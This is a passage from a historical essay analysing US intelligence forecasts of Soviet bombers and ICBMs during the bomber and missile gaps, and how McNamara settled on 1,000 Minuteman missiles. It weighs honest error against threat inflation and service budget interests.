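The intelligence services disagreed openly about these ranges. The Air Force wanted them to cover only bombers, with tankers counted separately, which would have brought the total to 700 to 950 aircraft in mid-1960. Army intelligence and the Joint Staff objected that even the lower figures required an increase in production that nobody had yet seen. The Navy expected the Soviet force to stay at the low end of the range until at least mid-1958. These positions suited the services' budget interests, since a large Soviet bomber fleet was an argument for more American bombers, and the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

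In the 1956 dispute over how many Bisons already existed, the Air Force exaggerated and the CIA corrected it. But the CIA submitted the forecasts of 700 and 800 bombers under its own director's name, and the Army formally dissented from the forecast of 800.

In another footnote to the November 1957 estimate, the Air Force's intelligence chief argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to become bolder over the next five years unless it gained clear military superiority, which he did not believe was attainable, or saw American resolve waver. So the Air Force, which expected the largest Soviet fleet, still did not expect the United States to fall clearly behind. Its case for more bombers makes more sense as an argument that the United States needed a larger margin than as a prediction of defeat.

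### Deception, error and advocacy

In their May 1957 study of deception, the agencies considered whether the Soviet Union had misled them about its bombers. They concluded that the programme was certainly real, because reliable observers had seen 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on 26 April 1956. They thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had tricked them into overcounting, since it had not used some easy methods of raising the count and had let through evidence that made them lower it. They could not disprove that it was keeping a small programme going to make them expect a large one later, or rule out "self-deception".

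Soviet deception therefore explains the shock of 1955 better than it explains the forecasts that followed. The repeated fly-past, an example of what Arms Control Wonk calls "deterrence on the cheap", added perhaps 10 aircraft to the number seen and 20 to the number assumed, and made a crash programme look plausible. It did not cause the prediction of 800 bombers in January 1957, when the agencies already had better evidence about production.

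Most of the error looks honest. The analysts stated their assumptions and warned that the figures might change. They also underestimated the number of Badgers, the newer Soviet medium bomber. In 1957 they found about 850 in long-range units, far more than they had expected. Some of the factories they thought capable of making heavy bombers seem to have been building Badgers instead. The January 1957 forecast is harder to excuse than the one of March 1956, because by then the Army had shown its colleagues exactly how far production would have to rise.

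The case for threat inflation is strongest for the Air Force's claim of almost 100 Bisons. Its intelligence chief had accepted a figure of about 40 in March 1956, so anyone in the service still using the higher number that summer was going well beyond the agreed evidence. LeMay's testimony is a milder case, since it was broadly in line with the official forecast but left senators more certain than the forecasters had claimed to be. Symington probably believed what he said, since he had been warning about Soviet airpower for years and had no access to the U-2 photographs.

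In their November 1957 estimate, the agencies thought technical trouble might partly explain why the Soviet Union had built so few heavy bombers, but they considered a deliberate choice more likely. Heavy bombers were expensive, Soviet leaders probably didn't expect a general war soon, and in an emergency they could send medium bombers on one-way missions until something better arrived. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been saying that missiles would make bombers less important, and Soviet rockets had put two satellites into orbit by the time the analysts finished the estimate. The analysts could not decide whether Khrushchev was preparing his own people for a smaller bomber force, excusing delays or trying to discredit the American bomber force.

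## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The forecasts of a huge Soviet bomber fleet collapsed at the end of 1957, but by then Americans were worried about a faster weapon. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach another continent. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, from the same test range. For the next four years American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that would soon leave the United States open to surprise attack. In those years the Soviet Union deployed only a handful of ICBMs and at no point had more than the United States.

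### Five hundred missiles from four launches

By December 1957 American analysts knew of four launches from the new range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had carried satellites. They had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961. According to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), they now moved that date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a CIA special National Intelligence Estimate, predicted that the Soviet Union would probably have up to 10 prototypes by the new date. It could have 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10, between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

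The change from "probably" to "could" was easy to miss. The analysts expected the 10 prototypes but thought 500 missiles merely feasible, and they said they had chosen 500 arbitrarily as the threshold for a "substantial" force. They also wrote that Moscow would seek a substantial force as quickly as possible, which encouraged readers to treat the feasible number as the expected one.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who thinks the figure of 500 missiles came from the bomber forecasts. Analysts had calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit its American targets. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan argues, Air Force intelligence applied the same figure to missiles. This is hard to prove, since the last big bomber forecast had been 800, of which 500 were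 Bisons. But it would explain why the end of the bomber gap did so little to weaken belief in a missile gap. The analysts had lost their evidence for the bombers but still believed the Soviet Union wanted a large force for attacking the United States, and Sputnik showed that it might build one with missiles.

Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts for a second opinion on early warning and the protection of civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In its secret report of November 1957, known as the Gaither report after its first chairman, the committee went well beyond those topics. It warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force, on the ground. It also recommended raising the planned American ICBM force from 80 to 600. Newspapers soon reported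 the main points.

The committee measured security by how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, so a country could have more weapons than its rival and still be in danger. This was a better measure than a count of missiles, but it depended on the same forecasts. The committee's approach also allowed for remedies other than matching Soviet numbers. Kaplan notes that the Air Force accepted the remedies that favoured more aircraft, such as spreading bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air. It resisted putting bombers in underground shelters, which might have reduced the need for the other remedies.

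In August 1958 the agencies replaced their December forecast with a new estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They now thought the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs by about 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

### Tests that never came

A new missile needs many test flights before anyone can rely on it, so a Soviet crash programme should have meant frequent launches from the range at Tyuratam. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM tests, and none for some time. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, now worked for Convair, which made the first American ICBM, the Atlas. He told Senator Symington, who had led the hearings on the bomber gap, and then Allen Dulles, the CIA director, that Dulles's staff were concealing many more tests from him. An inter-agency committee searched for the alleged tests and found none.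 It suspected that Lanphier's sources had been counting shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier correctly saw that his information was inconsistent. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests, so if the Soviet Union had carried out only six, it could not have 100 ICBMs ready by 1959 or 1960. Either the test count or the forecast had to be wrong. Lanphier, whose company would sell more missiles if the forecast was right, decided that the count was wrong.

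The CIA slowly came to the opposite conclusion. In August 1959 it consulted a panel of outside missile experts, who had expected the Soviet Union to have made 30 to 40 tests by then, but it had made only 25. The panel rejected the idea of a crash programme and decided that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. It reduced the forecast only slightly, however, and still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

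Khrushchev deliberately exaggerated Soviet missile strength. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He also boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

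### What Moscow could build and what it probably would

In the estimate they approved in February 1960, the agencies switched from counting missiles to counting launchers, since a missile in a warehouse is no use in the first hours of a war. They also tried to forecast what the Soviet Union would probably build instead of the most it could build. They expected it to have 35 launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961, with the low end based on one factory's output and the high end on two.

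In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, used the new approach to tell Congress there was no missile gap. A year earlier his predecessor had said the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, summoned Dulles to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles said the CIA also had new evidence about Soviet plans.

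Both men had a point. A forecast of what a rival will probably do is more useful than a list of what it could do, provided forecasters state the allowance for error separately. The slow pace of testing was also a good reason to lower the numbers. But a new method that made the danger look smaller in an election year was bound to seem politically convenient, and much of the evidence that might have reassured the senators was secret.

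Even the lower forecast could still cause alarm. In the version published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would make the Soviet Union very confident of severely damaging SAC's bases. After 1961 it would need far more, because the United States would have missiles in protected sites. The agencies therefore asked whether Soviet leaders might rush to deploy ICBMs before the opportunity passed.

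### Programmes A, B and C

After the Senate hearing, Dulles ordered the agencies to re-examine all the evidence. They evaluated about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have put ICBMs. By April 1960 they had confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, and they classed four other places as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

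The Air Force thought the search was missing Soviet ICBM sites, which was possible because the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs. Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union, and the agencies had to write their next estimate without new photographs.

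In that estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies replaced a single forecast with three "illustrative" Soviet programmes and recorded who believed in each. Dulles chose programme A, with 400 launchers by mid-1963; the Air Force chose B, with 700; and the Army and Navy chose C, with 200. The State Department's intelligence chief and two Pentagon officials expected something between A and B. For mid-1961, programmes A, B and C meant 150, 200 and 50 launchers respectively, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

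In late 1957 the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Under programme C, it would be 15 missiles ahead in mid-1961. Under A it would be 85 behind, and under B 135 behind. The agencies therefore disagreed about whether there would be a gap, as well as about its size.

One dissent came from the Army's intelligence chief. The other agencies said they had too little direct evidence to judge the size of the Soviet programme, so they had relied partly on what Soviet strategy seemed to require. The Army replied that much of the direct evidence was negative, because analysts had looked for launch sites and troop training and found neither. It argued that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

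### The election and McNamara's remark

Senator John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, made the missile gap part of his campaign. In October he said on television that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him, but the CIA's forecast also implied a Soviet lead in 1961. He had evidence for his warning but left out how weak that evidence was, so what he exaggerated was mainly the certainty of a Soviet lead.

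The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national intelligence estimates after 1958 and got its figures from the Air Force instead. Its strategists believed they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, published an influential article in January 1959 arguing that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack. He said that comparing numbers of missiles was beside the point, but the danger he described was much less urgent if the Army and Navy's lower estimates were right.

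Eisenhower was calmer, partly because he remembered the bomber gap. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to it, and the answer made him more willing to resist the new alarm. That August, Symington came to the White House and told Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but he did not mention the U-2, which was still secret.

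On 6 February 1961, less than three weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The newspapers printed it, and Kennedy said that it was too early to judge. McNamara was right, but the official estimate still supported Kennedy's campaign claim that there was a gap. Eight days later Sherman Kent, who oversaw the drafting of the estimates, dictated a note for briefings to Congress, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that the analysts would rather not give numbers, but that they gave them because the ICBM was too important to leave out.

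### Satellite photographs and a spy

The gap ended because the United States found a way to search most of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the CIA's secret Corona satellite programme returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, and no satellite photographed an ICBM site until December.

The Air Force's argument about hidden missiles was reasonable when the agencies had seen little of the Soviet Union, but it became much weaker as photographic coverage grew. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviets had 150 launchers in complexes of eight, or about 19 complexes scattered at random, and that photographs always revealed any complex they covered. If the photographs covered a tenth of the likely areas, the chance of missing all 19 would be 0.9^19, or about 14%. If they covered half, it would be about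 one in 500,000. Clouds or camouflage would raise the odds of missing a site.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American officers in April 1961 and told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the large ICBM force Khrushchev claimed to have hardly existed. His word alone could not settle the question, but it added to the evidence that the Soviet programme was small.

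In June 1961 the agencies still disagreed. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) sets out three ways to interpret the activity at Tyuratam, where the Soviet Union had used one massive launch pad for early tests and later built two simpler pads. If the massive pad was only for development and the simpler pads were the model for operational sites, the Soviet Union would have deployed few or no missiles before 1961. If the massive pad was also a model for operational sites, deployment could have begun in early 1960 and grown steadily since. The third possibility was a small first wave of deployment followed by a larger one. The analysts acknowledged that they could not determine the size of the deployed force from the test data.

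With photographs taken that summer, the agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. In September they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first missile was twice as bulky as an Atlas and depended on railways, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. It launched satellites well but was a poor weapon. Analysts had taken its successful tests as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely.

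Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had campaigned on the missile gap, published the gist of the new estimate. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, officially announced the change in a speech to business leaders. He said that after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. The United States was now well ahead by the Gaither committee's measure. The Kennedy administration had already begun to speed up missile building, and the Minuteman ICBM force would grow to 1,000.

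Sources still differ on how small the Soviet force was. The Arms Control Association counts two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, while the CIA's later figures in Bird and Bird show four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Both numbers are far below the forecasts. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the higher count includes pads at the Tyuratam test range, which could have fired missiles in an emergency and which American analysts sometimes counted.

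### Did each agency serve its own budget?

The services had much the same budget interests as in the bomber dispute, except that the Air Force now had ICBMs to pay for as well as bombers, and the Navy was about to deploy its own missiles on Polaris submarines. If budget interests determined the estimates, the Air Force's should be highest and the Army's and Navy's lowest, with the CIA's in between because it had no missiles to buy. The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers each agency expected.

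| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | State Department | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of majority range | High end of majority range | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | Between 150 and 200, towards the high end | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 75–125 | 4 |
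| September 1961 | Mid-1961 or current | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | Between 400 and 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 200–450 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 91 |

The order of the estimates is mostly what the budget explanation predicts. The Air Force's estimates also stayed higher than the others as the evidence improved. Between August 1960 and September 1961, it cut its forecast for mid-1963 by almost two thirds, but the other agencies cut theirs by more, so its forecast rose from 1.75 times the CIA's figure to about 2.5 times the midpoint of the majority's range. It had also been slow to share its list of suspected launch sites with the other agencies. Intelligence officers at SAC went further and claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barns and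 medieval monasteries.

Budget interests do not explain the State Department's estimates, however. The department had no weapons to buy, yet until September 1961 its estimates were usually higher than the CIA's. In June 1961 its intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, wanted the agencies to go back to reporting the largest force the Soviet Union could have, alongside the probable one. The timing of the Army and Navy's dissents is also hard to explain by budgets. The two services had the same budget interests in 1957 as in 1960, but Kaplan finds that they began to dissent on missile numbers only with the estimate for 1959. Budgets also cannot explain why nearly all the forecasts were so inaccurate. In August 1960 the Army and Navy had the lowest forecast for mid-1961, and it was still more than 12 times too high.

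Beliefs about Soviet aims explain the pattern at least as well. Inlow told Dulles in February 1960 that the agencies disagreed mainly because they had different views of what the Soviet Union wanted. The Air Force thought the Soviets wanted enough superiority to impose their will or destroy the United States, which would take many missiles. The CIA thought they would settle for a substantial force without trying to win a nuclear war. The Navy's low numbers may have been partly due to its intelligence official Keith Brewer, who had worked on the American atomic bomb project and refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had built a bomb. His general doubts about Soviet ability, which had made him badly wrong in 1949, brought him closer to the truth than most in 1960.

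Interest and belief are hard to separate, because people who spend their careers in a bomber force tend to think that bombers and missiles decide wars. An Air Force officer could have sincerely believed every number in programme B. The budget explanation therefore explains why the services disagreed, and why the Air Force was slow to change its mind, better than it explains the larger error. That error came from an assumption most of the services shared, that a country able to build hundreds of ICBMs would do so as soon as it could.

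### What the British made of the same evidence

British intelligence had much the same data as American intelligence, including American radar data and U-2 photographs, but its estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the Shadow*, reconstructs these estimates from the papers of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which drew up Britain's agreed assessments. In 1959 the committee had no evidence of large-scale ICBM production or deployment, and it had a report that the Soviet Union was slowing its ICBM programme to give priority to space flight. It was also more suspicious of Khrushchev's speeches than the CIA was, noting in January 1960 that he "frequently exaggerates".

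The British were not consistently sceptical. Another 1959 paper allowed that the Soviet Union might have "hundreds" of ICBMs by 1962. But the British generally expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it, and they were right about this missile.

The British did worse on the shorter-range missiles that could reach Britain. In 1958 the committee said that it had no proof that any Soviet ballistic missile was in service, and that it could not estimate how many the Soviet Union might fire at Britain. The Americans did much better. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for these missiles by mid-1961, and the new evidence of September 1961 supported a figure of 250 to 300.

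Neither the United States nor Britain could see how Soviet missiles moved from testing to deployment, so both relied on assumptions. The Americans tended to assume that deployment would follow quickly, as it did for the medium-range missiles but not for the ICBM. The British tended to expect delay, which made their ICBM estimates more accurate but would have made it harder to recognise how far the shorter-range programme had advanced. British analysts were less alarmed, but they were not better judges of evidence in general. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that countries always exaggerate the weapons aimed at them, since British estimates were least accurate for the missiles that threatened Britain most.

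O'Daly finds little evidence that military or industrial interests drove the British assessments. This fits the budget explanation of the American numbers but doesn't prove it, because the two countries also started from different assumptions.

### The CIA's defence

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on the estimates, wrote a paper defending them for possible use with the incoming administration. He conceded that the intelligence agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet ICBM prospects, but argued that their estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis without causing it. He blamed the crisis on the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space, and on public comparisons between forecast Soviet forces and planned American ones. He pointed out that the agencies neither made these comparisons "as such" nor published their estimates.

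Much of this is fair. The agencies were not responsible for Sputnik or Kennedy's campaign, and politicians who quoted the estimates often left out the warnings about how little evidence supported them. The analysts were mostly open about this lack of evidence, which makes their forecasts look more like honest error than threat inflation. But the claim about comparisons is true only in a narrow sense. The agencies had calculated how many Soviet missiles it would take to cripple SAC, and in August 1960 they gave dates by which programmes A and B would reach that number, so readers could infer a gap with almost no further information.

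Stoertz also recorded that, after the peak forecast of December 1957, the estimators meant to make "relatively gradual adjustments". Such caution protects an agency from having to reverse itself, but it also meant the forecasts came down more slowly than the evidence justified. The estimate that Kennedy's opponents needed in the 1960 campaign did not appear until ten months after the election.

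## Superiority confirmed and building continued, 1961–1968

In the autumn of 1961, as the missile gap disappeared from intelligence estimates, Robert McNamara was deciding how many missiles the United States should build over the next six years. The country was already far ahead, with about 6,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 300 by McNamara's account in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, an interview recorded long afterwards. The planned American missile numbers hardly changed for two years, though they should have fallen if leaders hold back once they know that their lead is large. Then, in 1964, McNamara capped the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, at 1,000 missiles, less than half the number the Air Force had wanted.

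### From 2,300 missiles to 1,000

Kennedy had begun to expand the Minuteman force while the missile gap was still the official view. In March 1961 he added three squadrons of 50 missiles each, according to *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961). By September the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in underground silos by mid-1967, and another 300 on railway wagons. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara recommended 900 in silos and 100 on wagons.

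McNamara based his plan on a Soviet force of 25 to 50 launchers, which he expected to reach 200 to 400 by mid-1964. Air Force intelligence expected about 850. McNamara pointed out that even then the two countries would have equal numbers of ICBMs and the United States would be well ahead in bombers and submarines. Within weeks the agencies settled on the lower figure of 10 to 25 launchers, but McNamara did not cut his plan.

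| Date | McNamara's goal for Minutemen in silos | Rival proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1961 | 900 by mid-1967, 1,100 by mid-1969 | Air Force: 2,300 by mid-1967 |
| August 1963 | 1,200 by mid-1969 | White House adviser: 950 |
| Mid-1964 | 1,000 | Air Force: 1,200 |
| November 1965 | 1,000 | |
| Late 1966 | 1,000, of which 400 would carry several warheads | |

The figure of 1,000 probably reflects the number of missiles already authorised more than any calculation. By late 1963 the government had authorised 950 Minutemen. The next budget provided for 50 more and deferred a decision on the last 200 of McNamara's 1,200, which the Pentagon never ordered.

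### Analysis and bargaining

McNamara's staff asked what American forces could destroy after a well-planned Soviet surprise attack, under optimistic, median and pessimistic assumptions. They compared his planned 1967 force of 1,887 land- and sea-based ballistic missiles with the services' planned force of 3,569. Either force would destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities in the median case and 68% in the pessimistic case. McNamara concluded that the services' extra weapons, which would cost about $10 billion over five years, would add very little because of "strongly diminishing returns".

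That was true of cities but not of many military targets. In the pessimistic case, the larger force would destroy 97% of unprotected ICBM sites instead of 43%, and 78% of support airfields instead of 7%. These were the targets the Air Force cared about. McNamara's better argument against trying to disarm the Soviet Union was that the Soviets could cheaply defeat the attempt by putting missiles in silos and submarines. He also warned that the attempt might provoke an arms race.

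General Curtis LeMay, now head of the Air Force, wanted enough weapons to strike first if the Soviet Union was clearly about to attack. LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, also complained that McNamara's staff had assumed a Soviet threat "of unrealistic dimensions". This complaint was consistent with his request for more missiles, because the United States might hope to destroy a small, exposed Soviet force. Discovering that the rival was weak could therefore raise the required margin. By November 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, had retreated from this goal and agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

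The services also bargained for their own weapons. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force wanted 600 more Minutemen and no additional Polaris missiles. The Navy wanted 160 Polaris missiles and at most 100 Minutemen. The chiefs' joint position was 128 Polaris missiles and 300 Minutemen. When the chiefs told McNamara they were worried about retiring the old B-47 bombers, he put five wings back into his plan.

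Kennedy's civilian and military advisers reviewed the result in November. According to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, all of them agreed that the country needed no more than McNamara proposed, and most thought his forces exceeded what could be justified on "purely military grounds." The advisers doubted that the public would agree. Many Americans believed that security required ever more missiles, and no administration had yet told them that the country was approaching the number it needed.

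A year later Kennedy was unconvinced. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he said in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962). McNamara's answer to the uncertainty that same day was to take the requirement, "double it and buy it", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He thought this was worth the money because the country could not risk having too few.

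In October 1963 Carl Kaysen, a White House national security adviser, examined McNamara's latest plan in a note that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Kaysen noticed that the reason for the missiles changed every year. In 1961 they were for striking Soviet forces, in 1962 for limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 mainly for destroying Soviet society. Over the three plans, the number of urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750, while the planned American force stayed at about 2,000 missiles. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might have settled on the smallest numbers the services would accept.

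Kaysen preferred 950 Minuteman missiles to 1,200 but did not press the point. The smaller force would save only $50 million in the coming year, and he did not want to give an opening to supporters of Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator who called for stronger forces. He predicted that Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief analyst, would respond by changing the rationale and keeping the figures. According to *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*, the Budget Bureau also proposed a smaller Minuteman force, and McNamara turned it down.

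McNamara's analysis gave him good reasons to refuse 2,300 missiles, but much weaker ones for choosing 1,200 over 950, or 950 over 700. The choice among those smaller numbers seems to have been political.

### How safety factors multiply

Pentagon planners tested American forces against two future Soviet forces, one close to the intelligence forecast and the other a "higher-than-expected" threat, which officials later called the "greater-than-expected" threat. McNamara's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) based the second force on the assumption that the Soviet Union would match American technology.

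The following year's version was more elaborate. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara imagined a Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence with more than 4,000 reliable interceptors by 1972. He added 150 large missiles, each carrying six warheads that could hit separate targets (MIRV). The two programmes would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years and raise its spending on strategic forces by about 40%. American intelligence had seen no sign of a Soviet MIRV programme, though McNamara warned that it might not detect one until three years before deployment. He called the combination "unlikely, but possible", and refused to plan against anything worse.

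This was worst-case planning with a limit, and because McNamara told the president which threat was expected and which was not, it was not threat inflation. The difficulty is that cautious assumptions multiply, as in the bomber forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American planners want to hit 400 Soviet missile sites after a surprise attack. They expect 80% of their own missiles to survive and 80% of the survivors to work. They need

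400 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) = 625 missiles.

An intelligence officer who fears that some sites are hidden raises the number of targets by a quarter, to 500. Another analyst suspects that Soviet missiles are more accurate than they appear, and lowers the share of American missiles that survive to 64%. An engineer who distrusts the test record lowers reliability to 64% as well. The requirement is now

500 ÷ (0.64 × 0.64) = 1,221 missiles.

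Each of the three changes alone raises the requirement by 25%, so together they nearly double it (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). If each cautious assumption has a one-in-five chance of being accurate or not cautious enough, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are is 1 in 125. A defence secretary who then doubles the result for safety is allowing for the same uncertainties twice. In the test for holding back, *e* should cover the error in the whole estimate, so planners should add it once, at the end.

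Kaysen made the same calculation for the real plan. McNamara's pessimistic case for 1969 combined six unfavourable assumptions about Soviet defences, Soviet forces and American missiles. Even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, which Kaysen considered generous, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. This figure assumes that the six were independent, but a Soviet government that decided to spend much more would probably improve its missiles and defences together, so the true chance could have been higher.

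The Air Force's case for 1,200 Minutemen in 1964 grew in a similar way, as the National Security Archive's *Air Force Proposed Changes to the Tentative Force Guidance* shows. Air Force planners wanted one working missile for each urgent target and expected about 70% of missiles to work, so they assigned six targets to every ten missiles, or 1.67 missiles per target. The roughly 590 targets they knew of required 985 missiles, almost exactly the force McNamara had already planned. Citing "prudence," they then added 60 to 80 targets for unknown sites, which raised the total to some 1,100 missiles. A forecast of Soviet building up to 1970 brought it to about 1,500. The Air Force asked for 1,200 as a sensible minimum.

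This method required 1.67 additional American missiles for every new Soviet missile site, so the United States had to build faster than the Soviet Union just to keep up.

### The case for planning against the worst

McNamara's main defence was that building too few missiles would be a much worse mistake than building too many. The 250 Minutemen that Kaysen wanted to drop would cost about $1 billion over five years. If a nuclear war would cost even $1 trillion, lowering the chance of war by one in a thousand would justify buying them. But this argument still needs evidence that the missiles would lower that chance at all. By the Pentagon's own figures, they would raise the expected share of the Soviet population killed from 68% to 71%. It is hard to imagine that increase deterring a Soviet leader who was not already deterred.

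The information was also poor, and some of the doubts were about American weapons. As late as December 1967, the State Department's *Changing US-Soviet Strategic Relationships* treated silo hardness and missiles' accuracy and reliability in use as open to a wide range of estimates.

Lead times were another argument for building early, since a government that waits for proof may be unable to catch up. LeMay warned in 1961 that the decision on a larger Minuteman force could not wait beyond the next budget. McNamara concluded that it could. He planned to expand the factories until they could make more than 60 missiles a month, which would let him deliver extra Minutemen about 26 months after ordering them, and he was confident that the United States would notice a large Soviet build-up in time. Spare factory capacity is a cheaper hedge than finished missiles and provokes the rival less. That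 option was a good reason to refuse the Air Force's numbers, and it could have justified a smaller force than McNamara's own.

The best evidence for McNamara's caution came in 1966, when the Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs faster than the previous year's National Intelligence Estimate had forecast. Officials now expected 600 to 700 operational Soviet launchers in the 1968 budget year, instead of 514 to 582. According to the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), this was still within the "higher than expected" case on which officials had based the American programme. Because McNamara had already allowed for the faster pace, he did not need to order more Minutemen.

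### Assured destruction as a fixed requirement

McNamara had looked for a standard that the Soviet Union could not raise simply by building more missiles. Arms Control Wonk (2011) explains that a requirement to limit damage by destroying Soviet weapons was open-ended, because the Soviet Union could always add targets. The number of large Soviet cities, however, hardly changed from year to year.

Under McNamara's standard of assured destruction, the United States needed enough weapons to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. He set this out for President Johnson in a December 1964 memorandum that the National Security Archive entitles *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (1964). The standard fixed the level of damage but not the force needed to inflict it. Planners had to calculate that force for the worst conditions they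 could reasonably suppose, according to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, and a large Soviet ABM system would increase it.

Kaysen's note includes the Pentagon's 1963 estimates of what different forces would do to the Soviet Union in 1969. Every row includes Polaris missiles and other weapons.

| Minutemen | People killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | People killed, pessimistic case | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
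| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 70% | 18% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 82% | 25% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 88% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 90% | 33% | 55% |

In the expected case, returns diminish early. The United States could kill almost half the Soviet population with no Minutemen, and the last 450 missiles in the table add only five percentage points. In the pessimistic case, going from 950 to 1,200 missiles adds about as many deaths per missile as going from 600 to 950. No one could therefore use diminishing returns alone to decide where to stop without first choosing how pessimistic to be.

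The damage criterion was just as flexible. Killing 30% of the Soviet population and destroying half of industry in the pessimistic case would take 1,200 Minutemen, which reached 30% and 51%. Killing 25% and destroying 45% would take 950. In February 1965 McNamara told Congress that the Soviet Union would be finished as a major power if it lost a quarter to a third of its people and about two-thirds of its industry. By December 1966 his officials were using 20% to 30% of the population and half of industry. Although this criterion was easier to meet, the Minuteman force was still 1,000.

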